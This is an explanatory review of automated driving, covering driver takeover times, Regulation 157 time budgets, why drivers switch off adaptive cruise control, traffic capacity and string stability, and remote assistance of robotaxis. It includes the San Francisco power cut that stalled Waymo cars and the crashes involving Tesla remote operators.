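With a million takeover requests a year, 2% is 20,000 late takeovers. The driver also needs time to complete the manoeuvre. If a lane change takes 3 seconds and the driver has 7 seconds in total, the driver has to start it within 4 seconds, and even with the smaller spread about 17% of drivers would start too late. The real share might be lower, because drivers hurry when they can see a situation is urgent.

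Real takeover times may have an even longer tail than this example. Experiments usually leave out people who never respond, since they have no takeover time to report, and few experiments include people who are asleep or drunk. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, so the average gives some information about slow drivers. But they warn that their results cannot show how likely a crash is or what time budget would be safe.

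### A quick takeover can be a bad one

In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, reviewed by Liang and colleagues, drivers at 120 km/h took over in 2.10 seconds on average when the time budget was 5 seconds and in 2.89 seconds when it was 7. The shorter budget led to faster takeovers but left only 2.9 seconds for the rest of the manoeuvre, compared with 4.1 for the longer one. McDonald and colleagues report that shorter budgets generally lead to harder braking, less steady steering and more crashes.

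Takeover quality is how well the person drives after taking over. Researchers measure it in many ways, including the shortest time to collision, the hardest braking, the position in the lane and the number of crashes. These measures can conflict. Braking as hard as possible keeps the time to collision long but may alarm the passengers and the driver behind. Studies that use different measures can therefore rank the same takeovers differently.

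Some conditions affect how well drivers take back control more clearly than how quickly they respond. Many studies found that a hands-free task does not delay the driver's first input. But after such tasks, drivers tend to brake instead of steering, and they come closer to a collision. They may be braking to gain time to work out what is happening.

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), Liang, Kästle and colleagues analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 people to see what predicts speed and quality. Drivers who were more aware of the traffic responded faster. Quality depended more on spare capacity, which Ray Fuller's theory of task difficulty describes as the difference between what drivers can handle and what the situation demands. A louder alarm might therefore make drivers take the wheel sooner without making the lane change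 that follows any safer.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, added a peppermint scent to the alarm. When they released the scent 3 seconds before the alarm, participants remembered smelling it in only 2 of 8 takeovers. The experiment had 18 participants and several technical failures, so it could not show whether the scent helped.

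### Can a request come too early?

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how long the time budget should be. The studies they compare in detail recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The most common choice in experiments is 7 seconds, although several researchers found it too short for distracted drivers.

Liang and colleagues argue in their review that a time budget can also be too long. If the obstacle is still far away, the driver may take the request for a false alarm and go back to reading. They therefore describe an inverted U, in which the outcome improves as the budget grows, peaks and then slowly declines. They drew this curve from a qualitative reading of the literature and have not yet measured it.

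The evidence is good for the first half of the curve but thin for the decline. Of eleven studies in the review's comparison of time budgets, eight recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested, so they could not have found that a budget was too long. One of the other three tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, partly because it aimed for an efficient takeover as well as a safe one. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

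The decline also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high after the peak, and attribute the decline mainly to inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver. Inefficient takeovers may also disturb surrounding traffic. But a carmaker concerned mostly with avoiding crashes would find little reason in the review to cut a 15-second time budget to 10.

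The car could also use a two-stage system, with one signal to warn the driver that a takeover is coming and a second to request it. An early first signal is less likely to seem like a false alarm, because the driver does not have to act on it yet.

### A budget that adapts to the driver

Since some drivers need longer than others, Liang and colleagues propose to adapt the budget to the person and the situation:

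time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from cues such as where the driver is looking, whether the driver's hands are free and how heavy the traffic is. The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first input, and it also has to cover errors in the prediction.

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) looked for a suitable buffer by testing 57 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the participant did a memory task, pressing a button whenever a blue box moving around a screen returned to an earlier position. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car requested a takeover 7 seconds before it would reach a crash in its lane. The participant had to change lanes, pass the crash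 and hand control back.

Each participant did this nine times, with three versions of the memory task and 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre. Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, participants braked harder, came closer to the crash and felt less safe. They drove most smoothly and were most satisfied when the takeover buffer was 5 to 6 seconds.

The time budget was always 7 seconds, so the buffer was whatever remained after the participant's first input. Participants with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds had responded within 1 to 2 seconds, and they may have been more skilful or had an easier task. The result therefore does not show that giving drivers a 5-second buffer causes better takeovers. To test that, researchers would have to vary the budget.

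The participants also said how much more or less time they would have liked. Liang and colleagues summarise the answers in a formula:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

A driver who took over in 2 seconds would typically want 7.9 seconds, and one who took 4 seconds would want 9.6. A simple rule derived from the same answers has the car add 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one.

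Around 3 seconds, the rule can give a slower driver less time than a faster one. A driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds gets a budget of 9.25 seconds, but a driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A carmaker would have to smooth out this drop before using the rule.

The rule matched the time participants wanted better than a fixed 7 seconds did, with a 13% smaller average error. But most participants had found 7 seconds too short, and the rule always gives more than that, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done just as well without requiring the car to predict anything. No one drove with the adaptive budget, so its effect on safety is unknown.

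An adaptive budget also works only if the car detects the problem early enough. The car can adjust when it announces the end of the motorway, but if its sensors first detect an obstacle 6 seconds away, it cannot give a slow driver 9 seconds.

### What Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 calls the takeover request a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the system normally waits at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It then switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre immediately.

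For an event it knows about in advance, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough to stop before it gets there. If the car keeps a steady speed for the 10 seconds, it needs this much road:

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

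A map can show an exit half a kilometre ahead, but the car's sensors may not detect roadworks or fallen cargo at that distance. The system must signal the driver to take back control as soon as it detects such an unexpected event. If a collision becomes imminent, the system must brake or swerve by itself.

The simulator results apply only partly to real Level 3 cars. In many of the experiments, including the one in Delft, a crash blocks the lane and the participant has to get past it. A car that complies with Regulation 157 must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle without help, so its driver is more likely to get a request to take over because of an exit, bad weather or missing lane markings. A slow response is then less dangerous because the car can still stop, whereas in the simulator only the participant could prevent the collision.

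The 10 seconds seem reasonable for most drivers. By the formula from Delft, they would be enough for anyone who takes over within about 4.5 seconds. In the lognormal example with the smaller spread, 0.3% of drivers would not have responded by the time the car began to stop. To identify some of the slowest drivers in advance, the regulation requires the system to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over.

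The minimum-risk manoeuvre does not remove all danger. A car that stops in a motorway lane is safer than one that nobody controls, but the drivers behind it may not expect it to stop.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz received German approval for a Level 3 system under Regulation 157 in December 2021. At first the system worked in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Liang and colleagues note that it gives the driver 10 seconds to take over. BMW later offered a Level 3 system too.

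Both companies are giving up Level 3 for the time being and expanding driver assistance instead, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. Mercedes plans to introduce a hands-free system in Germany at the end of 2026 that works on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Drivers must always be ready to take over, Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*. A second system, due in the first half of 2027, will follow a whole route through city traffic. King (2026) describes it as "Level 2++" in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, but the SAE scale has no such level, and the system counts as Level 2.

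A driver who switches from the old system to the new ones can travel faster and on more roads, but is no longer guaranteed 10 seconds to take back control.

The change also makes it harder to find out how customers respond to takeover requests. All the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined date from 2018 or earlier, before Mercedes had its approval, and the 1,143 takeovers on real roads came from test drivers. Better data may already exist, because Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to record each transition demand, driver takeover and minimum-risk manoeuvre. If carmakers published these records, researchers could see how often customers take longer than 10 seconds or do not respond at all.

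## Why do drivers switch automation off, and what does that do to traffic?

Drivers usually take back control by choice rather than in response to a takeover request. In *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2020), 23 people drove a BMW with adaptive cruise control (ACC) on a motorway near Munich during rush hour. Control passed back to the driver 378 times, and the driver chose this in 326 cases. The ACC switched itself off in the other 52, mostly because the car had stood still for more than 3 seconds. It issued only two takeover requests, both when another vehicle cut in.

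### What prompts a driver to step in

The Munich drivers could end ACC by braking or pressing a button. They could also override it by pressing the accelerator, and ACC resumed when they released the pedal. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017), in *Resuming manual control or not?*, examined the same drives second by second, leaving out interventions within 10 seconds of a lane change. In about six and a half hours of following another vehicle with ACC on, drivers ended it 55 times and overrode it 106 times, an average of one intervention about every two and a half minutes.

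The researchers fitted a model in which each action has a score that depends on the traffic:

chance of ending ACC in the next second = e^D ÷ (1 + e^D + e^O)

D is the score for ending ACC, O is the score for overriding it, and the 1 stands for leaving it on. D rises by 0.106 for each km/h by which the driver is faster than the car ahead. At 10 km/h faster, it rises by 1.06, which makes the odds of ending ACC rather than leaving it on e^1.06, or 2.9, times as high. The other scores work the same way:

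| Situation | Action | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h faster than the car ahead, instead of the same speed | End ACC | 2.9 |
| A vehicle cuts in within the next 3 s | End ACC | 5.9 |
| Less than 1.6 km before an exit | End ACC | 6.9 |
| ACC brakes at 1 m/s² instead of holding its speed | Override | 4.6 |
| A vehicle has just cut in | Override | 6.8 |
| ACC has been on for 5 s instead of 50 s | Override | 5.5 |

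Drivers therefore tended to end ACC when they saw a difficulty coming and to override it when it held them back. The figure for expected cut-ins is uncertain because the researchers counted vehicles that did cut in and assumed that drivers had foreseen every one. Ending ACC by braking also opens a gap, which may have caused some of the cut-ins. The participants all worked for BMW and drove the route only once, so other drivers may intervene more or less often.

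### From a feeling of risk to a decision

A driver who wants the car to slow down can end ACC, but lowering the set speed may be enough. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2018) included both options in the model they present in *Continuous-discrete choices of control transitions and speed regulations*, which is based on Ray Fuller's theory of task difficulty. The modelled driver ends ACC or lowers the set speed if the situation feels too risky, and overrides ACC or raises the set speed if it feels too easy.

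Leaving out acceleration and random variation, the feeling of risk rises and falls with:

0.030 × closing speed in km/h − 0.061 × headway in seconds + 0.45 × number of vehicles about to cut in

Closing on the car ahead at 10 km/h adds 0.30 to the risk a driver feels, but following it 1 second closer adds only 0.06. A vehicle about to cut in adds as much as closing at 15 km/h. Drivers who scored high on patience and care in a questionnaire accepted a narrower range of risk with adaptive cruise control (ACC) on. Drivers who felt too much risk were more likely to switch ACC off near on-ramps and exits than elsewhere.

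The full version, *Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations* (2018), concludes that Fuller's theory can explain these decisions. This conclusion is modest because the researchers inferred how much risk the drivers felt from the same decisions the model was meant to explain.

### Distrust, passengers and the pleasure of driving

A car's data does not show some of the reasons drivers switch automation off. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and a test version of its Full Self-Driving system. Many switched the automation off because they expected it to fail, for example at a turn or near an object in the road. Others did so because a passenger was uncomfortable, because the car's behaviour might anger other drivers, or because they enjoyed driving.

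Nordhoff counted how often words for a reason appeared close to words for switching automation off. Turns came up 186 times and passengers' discomfort 28 times. These counts reflect what people talked about, which may differ from what most often makes them intervene.

In a survey of people who use partial automation, *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust*, 76% said they switched it off when they did not trust it, and 68% when driving was fun. Only 22% did so when they noticed they were getting sleepy. Manual driving is also dangerous for a sleepy person, but the low figure means designers cannot count on drivers to stop using a system when they become unfit to supervise it.

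### The seconds after the switch

In dense traffic near Munich, average speed fell from 44.4 to 33.9 km/h in the 4 seconds after drivers switched off adaptive cruise control (ACC). In light traffic, it fell from 126 to 105 km/h in 8 seconds. When drivers overrode ACC in dense traffic, they sped up by about 6.5 km/h in 5 seconds.

The change of control did not necessarily cause the slowing. Drivers used the brake to end ACC in 100 of 119 cases, and the ACC might have slowed down too if they had left it on. Varotto and colleagues also compared how two drivers braked just after ending ACC with how they braked during later manual driving, at similar gaps and closing speeds. One braked at 1.15 m/s² on average just after ending ACC but at only 0.18 m/s² later, and the other showed the same pattern. This is better evidence that drivers brake unusually hard at the switch, but it covers only a few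 seconds of driving, and something else, such as an expected cut-in, may have prompted them to brake.

Drivers can also end up very close to the car ahead. In their Dutch study of speeding and short headways, Varotto and colleagues cite an earlier road study that compared the 10 seconds before drivers stopped using ACC with the 10 seconds after. The shortest headway was under 1 second in 32% of cases before and 65% after.

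For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeover cases from 364 drivers on ordinary roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the 5 seconds after disengagement than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

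This shows that the danger often continues after the driver takes control, so a car's emergency braking should remain available. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, since time to collision was already falling when they stepped in and braking takes a moment to reverse that.

Wang and Zhou also used drivers' braking after they took over to predict how a person would have driven just before. Drivers were more likely to step in when the car was closing faster than this prediction. For each additional 0.01 per second in inverse time to collision, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. This fits Goodrich and Boer's idea that drivers find a car easier to understand if it brakes as they would. But the comparison with human braking only slightly improved forecasts of when drivers would step in.

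### What California's reports counted

Test drivers switch automation off too, and California has required companies to report this every year since 2014. Under the old rule, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies also reported the distance driven and the circumstances. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. The department says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

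Comparing companies by their disengagement rates can make a more cautious company look worse. Suppose two companies test identical cars, and each fleet makes 10 errors in 100,000 km that would cause a crash. One company's operators step in only for those 10 errors. The other's also step in 90 times when the car would have coped, because they cannot be sure in advance that it will. The first company reports one disengagement every 10,000 km and the second reports one every 1,000 km. The second company's cars look ten times worse, although its testing is probably safer. A company could improve its figure by telling its operators to wait longer before stepping in.

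In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that it dropped disengagement reports because they included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The state adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead, along with the distance driven:

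- System failures: cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.
- Immobilisations: cases in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it away, on the spot or remotely.
- Hard braking during tests: a loss of at least 3 m/s while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or higher.

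Under the new rules, a cautious operator will inflate these figures less, but some useful warnings may also go unreported. If a car misjudges a cut-in without malfunctioning, and the test driver brakes in time, the company might not have to report it, depending on how broadly it interprets "system failure". The data on immobilisations and hard braking should be more useful for judging the effect on traffic, because both can delay or endanger the people behind.

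### Longer gaps, fewer cars

The gaps that automated cars keep affect how many vehicles a road can carry. If every vehicle follows at the same headway and speed, the capacity of a lane is:

vehicles per hour = 3,600 ÷ (headway + 7 m ÷ speed)

The 7 m is the length of a vehicle plus the gap it leaves at a standstill. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a vehicle travels this distance in 0.28 seconds.

| Headway | Vehicles per hour in one lane |
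|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 2,810 |
| 1.5 s | 2,020 |
| 1.8 s | 1,730 |
| 2.2 s | 1,450 |

The BMW in Munich offered headways from 1.0 to 2.2 seconds. If all drivers moved from 1.5 to 2.2 seconds, the lane would lose 28% of its capacity. If only 30% of them did, it would lose about 10%. In light traffic, the longer headway does not reduce traffic flow because the lane has spare capacity.

ACC could also reduce capacity in stop-and-go traffic. After 3 seconds at a standstill, the Munich car did not move off until the driver pressed the accelerator, so an inattentive driver could hold up everyone behind. The newer BMWs in the Dutch study could restart by themselves after stops of up to 30 seconds, and the Tesla after stops of up to 5 minutes.

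### When a small slowdown grows

Traffic depends on more than the average gap between cars, because one driver's braking can spread to the cars behind. A line of cars is string stable if a change in speed gets smaller as it passes from car to car. If the change gets larger, a slight slowdown can turn into a jam with no visible cause.

After ending ACC in dense traffic, the Munich drivers slowed by about 2.9 m/s. If each car behind slowed by 5% more than the one ahead, the thirtieth would have to slow by 2.9 × 1.05³⁰, or about 12.6 m/s. It would stop, because the traffic was moving at only 12.3 m/s. If each car instead slowed by 5% less, the thirtieth would slow by only 0.6 m/s.

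An engineer can work out which of these will happen from the design of the ACC. A simple system might set its acceleration as follows:

acceleration = k × (gap − T × own speed) + c × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

T is the headway setting, k is the strength of the response to a wrong gap, and c is the strength of the response to a difference in speed. Ignoring delays in the sensors and brakes, a line of such cars is string stable if:

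k × T² + 2 × c × T ≥ 2

With k at 0.1, c at 0.5 and a headway of 1.5 seconds, the left side is about 1.7, so slowdowns can grow. The designer can fix this by lengthening the headway to 2.2 seconds, which gives about 2.7 but reduces capacity. Raising c to 0.7 at the original headway gives about 2.3 without reducing capacity, but the car would respond more strongly to small changes in speed, which some passengers may dislike. Real delays make stability harder to achieve.

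Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, tested the ACC of a 2015 luxury electric car. The best-fitting models of its behaviour were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest headway setting, although they damped some disturbances. Whether an unstable system damps or amplifies a disturbance depends on how quickly the speed changes. An ACC with the first settings in the example above would damp speed changes that repeat every 10 seconds but amplify those that repeat every minute.

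The same research group then tested seven models on sale in the United States for *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) and found all seven string unstable. In a line of identical cars, a slowdown of 6 mph (10 km/h) at the front grew to 25 mph (40 km/h), at which point the ACC in the last car disengaged and its driver had to take over just as the traffic was slowing sharply. These results show that replacing a driver with ACC does not by itself make traffic smoother, but they do not show that ACC is worse than human drivers, who also create such waves.

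### One car on a ring, a hundred on a motorway

A suitable controller can damp stop-and-go waves that other drivers create. In experiments published in 2018, Raphael Stern and colleagues had just over 20 cars drive around a single-lane ring in Arizona, and waves formed although nothing blocked the road. When one car held a steadier speed and used the gap ahead of it as a buffer instead of copying every stop, the waves largely disappeared. In the best test, fuel use fell by about 40% and the number of cars passing a given point rose by about 14%.

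Drivers on the ring could not overtake or cut in. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tried a similar idea with 100 cars in ordinary rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The researchers used roadside camera recordings to estimate energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. This estimate is less certain than a fuel measurement, and lower energy use does not show that the motorway carried more vehicles.

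The results also depend on drivers leaving the system on. To damp a traffic wave, a car must sometimes hold back while the vehicle ahead pulls away. In the 2017 Munich model, the odds of overriding ACC were 1.8 times as high when the car ahead was 10 km/h faster. A driver who sees only a growing gap may press the accelerator and undo the benefit for everyone behind. A message saying that the car is holding back because of a jam further on might help.

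### Many handovers in one place

Handovers may disrupt traffic most when many cars reach the limit of their automation at the same place, such as the start of roadworks. The EU-funded project TransAID studied this in simulated traffic. In its model, a car that requests a takeover can first open a larger gap to the car ahead. The driver responds after a variable delay and drives less well than usual at first, then gradually recovers. If the driver does not respond in time, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre and may stop in its lane.

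The project proposed spreading the requests along the road. A simple calculation shows why this can help. Suppose 40% of cars are automated, and they widen their headway from 1.5 to 3 seconds before handing over:

- All requests at one point: the average headway there is 2.1 seconds, so the lane can carry about 1,510 vehicles an hour.
- Requests spread out, so that only a quarter of the automated cars have a wide gap at any one point: the average headway is 1.65 seconds, and the lane can carry about 1,870.

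If 1,800 vehicles an hour arrive, the first arrangement causes a jam and the second does not. This result assumes that drivers close the gap soon after they take over. If they need longer to recover, the wide gaps overlap and more of the benefit disappears.

The outcome also depends on the slowest drivers. With 1,800 vehicles an hour, 40% automation means 720 takeover requests an hour. In the earlier example, where the median takeover time was 2.5 seconds, 0.3% or 2.4% of drivers took longer than 10 seconds, depending on how widely the times varied. At those rates, about 2 or 17 cars an hour would start to stop on the motorway. A simulation that gave every driver the average takeover time would predict none.

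### Where safety and efficiency conflict

The needs of the driver and of traffic conflict most clearly over headway. A longer headway gives the driver more time to take over, but it reduces capacity once the road is full. A car could keep a moderate headway most of the time and widen it only before a handover. This would give the driver extra room when least prepared, and it would reduce capacity less than a constantly long headway, provided that takeover requests are spread out.

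Sudden braking is bad for safety and efficiency. An earlier, gentler slowdown gives the cars behind more time to respond and is less likely to grow into a jam. Varotto and colleagues suggest that ACC should slow down automatically where drivers usually switch it off, such as when approaching a slower vehicle, so that drivers might leave it on. They also suggest that it should speed up where drivers usually override it, but this is harder to justify. Speeding up could help clear a queue, but after another car cuts in, it would shorten a gap that is already small.

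A driver who seldom needs to step in may come to rely on the car, as Goodrich and Boer feared, so fewer disengagements are not always an improvement. An ACC that slows down earlier should therefore show the driver what it is responding to, so the driver can notice when it has missed something.

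## What changes when the operator is outside the vehicle?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so when it gets stuck, help usually comes over a mobile network. A remote assistant only advises the vehicle, while a remote driver steers and brakes it from a desk. The two jobs make very different demands on the network and the operator.

### Answering a question or steering the car

Suppose a driverless car stops behind a van and cannot determine whether the van is parked. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras and suggests a path around it. The car checks the path against what its sensors detect at that moment, and waits if a cyclist is coming. If the assistant's answer arrives two seconds late, the car is delayed by little more than two seconds.

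The car should also stay safe if nobody answers its request. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, has made this a safety requirement. A lorry that gets no response must carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

A remote driver has to react to events on the road, so any communication delay slows the car's response. The driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and each correction takes another moment to reach the car. If each of these delays is 0.25 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m before a correction can take effect, even if the driver reacts instantly.

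Delay also makes steering less stable. In the crossover model, adding 0.5 seconds to a driver's own delay of 0.3 seconds lowers the maximum stable gain (how strongly the driver can correct an error without losing stability) from about 5.2 to about 2 per second. The driver therefore has to correct more gently, which is safe only at lower speeds.

Remote drivers and remote assistants both rely on camera images, which can distort distances, and neither can feel the vehicle move. These limits are a bigger handicap for the driver, who has to judge speed and position continuously, than for the assistant, who may only have to judge whether a van is parked.

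A remote driver must pay attention throughout the drive, while a remote assistant works only when a request arrives. The assistant therefore avoids the vigilance problem of supervising a Level 2 car, but starts each request without having seen how the situation developed.

### Experiments on delay and awareness

In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the car usually responded quickly to steering commands but could take up to 0.75 seconds. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, the car travels about 4 m in 0.75 seconds. An average delay can hide such peaks. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that remote drivers cope better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. Drivers can learn to compensate for a constant delay by steering earlier, but this doesn't work when the delay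 keeps changing.

*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) provides the best evidence from real streets. It covers 25 trainees who drove cars remotely in Las Vegas for the company Vay, where Hans works. A safety driver sat in each car. In 14,292 km of driving, the safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, about once every 78 km. Typical mistakes were braking late for traffic signs and responding impatiently to other road users. Most problems occurred in a trainee's first 200 km.

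The improvement with practice suggests that training helps a good deal. But the trainees drove only in daylight and dry weather, on roads with limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h), and the count excludes interventions for technical failures. Hans and Adamy did not compare the trainees' remote driving with their driving from inside the car, so the 78 km figure does not show how much of the difficulty came from driving remotely.

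For assistants, the main question is how quickly a person can understand an unfamiliar scene. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reviews experiments on this. In one, people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the other cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well and at least 20 seconds to judge the cars' relative speeds. In another, drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of hidden or developing hazards.

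At some companies, remote assistants answer within seconds. An assistant who has looked at a scene for 5 seconds can probably say whether a road is closed, but may not know how fast the traffic in the next lane is moving. These companies therefore have good reason to ask assistants narrow questions and leave judgements of speed to the vehicle.

### How many assistants does a fleet need?

Because assistants work only on request, one person can serve many vehicles:

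people busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

For 1,000 vehicles and requests that take one minute each:

- One request an hour: 1,000 × 1 × 1 ÷ 60, or about 17 people
- Six requests an hour: 1,000 × 6 × 1 ÷ 60 = 100 people

A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, so 1,000 cars under remote control would need 1,000 people.

Seventeen assistants would not be enough in practice, because some requests arrive while everybody is busy. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives these waits for one request an hour:

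| Assistants on duty | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 17 | 2 min 43 s |
| 20 | 6 s |
| 25 | 0.3 s |

Three extra assistants almost eliminate the wait. But if something makes every vehicle request help six times an hour, the 20 assistants on duty will at first receive 100 requests a minute and be able to answer only 20. Waiting vehicles send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. By then, about 800 of the 1,000 vehicles are standing still, and each request takes about 40 minutes to resolve.

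The table assumes that vehicles run into difficulty independently of one another. A power cut affects hundreds of them at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire and the power cut that followed knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers lost power at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

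Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account to California's utilities commission. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant before proceeding. This caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual number and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

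Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the vehicle continued by itself. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently counting each stop as a separate vehicle.

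Confirmation requests caused some of these stops, but Waymo has not published how many. It points out that the total also includes cars caught in congestion or held up by other drivers' erratic behaviour. Waymo's own cars caused some of the congestion. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Assistants may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

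The staffing formula suggests that the average demand was manageable. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If 7,000 crossings had each required a one-minute answer, and the requests had come evenly over the six hours before the suspension, about 19 assistants could have handled them. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide.

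The real load is unknown because Waymo has not said how many requests the cars sent or how many assistants were available that evening. The assistants were also serving other cities. But the calculation fits Waymo's explanation that a "concentrated spike" caused the backlog, and it shows why a company should plan its staffing for the worst hour.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate because the software determined when a car asked for confirmation and where it waited, and Waymo admits that it designed these checks for an earlier, smaller stage of its service.

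Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is a better remedy for power cuts than hiring more assistants, because it reduces the requests that cause the queue. It would not help much in an emergency where cars needed help with other problems, or if the mobile network failed too.

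The stopped cars also obstructed emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. According to the California State Assembly, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

### What Waymo and Tesla told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of its assistants worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

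According to Waymo's letter to the senator, about half of the roughly 70 assistants on duty at any time are in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half are in two Philippine cities. They answer questions and suggest paths, which the car can reject. Only a team in the United States handles collisions and other emergencies. The letter says that Waymo has never used remote driving. The emergency team has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering held at a fixed angle, but had used it only in training.

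Waymo had 3,000 vehicles at the time and 70 assistants on duty, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. If all the vehicles were on the road, the assistants could answer about 1.4 one-minute requests per vehicle per hour, working without a pause. Waymo would not say how often its cars send requests, but it did say that the cars resolve the vast majority of them on their own before an assistant answers.

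*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of the companies has enough staff.

The report also objects to the longer delay from the Philippines, typically 0.25 seconds one way, against 0.15 seconds from American centres. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. This is a weak argument against Waymo's overseas centres, because their staff do not drive, and an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when the whole exchange takes several seconds. The report's concern that Philippine staff need only a local driving licence is more relevant, since some questions depend on American traffic rules.

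Tesla's remote staff, who work in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California, may drive a car directly. Tesla describes this in its letter as a last resort. The operator can take control only when the car is stationary or nearly stationary, and can drive it at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla argues that this lets staff move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for somebody to reach it.

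### When the remote worker makes a mistake

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes with a Tesla operator driving remotely:

- July 2025: drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h).
- January 2026: hit a construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h).
- May 2026: hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph (3 km/h) while trying to leave a dead-end road in Houston.

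According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the first two crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would not include the successful ones. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how often Tesla's staff drive remotely. The crashes do show that a low speed limit reduces damage but does not give the operator a good view of a kerb or a stump.

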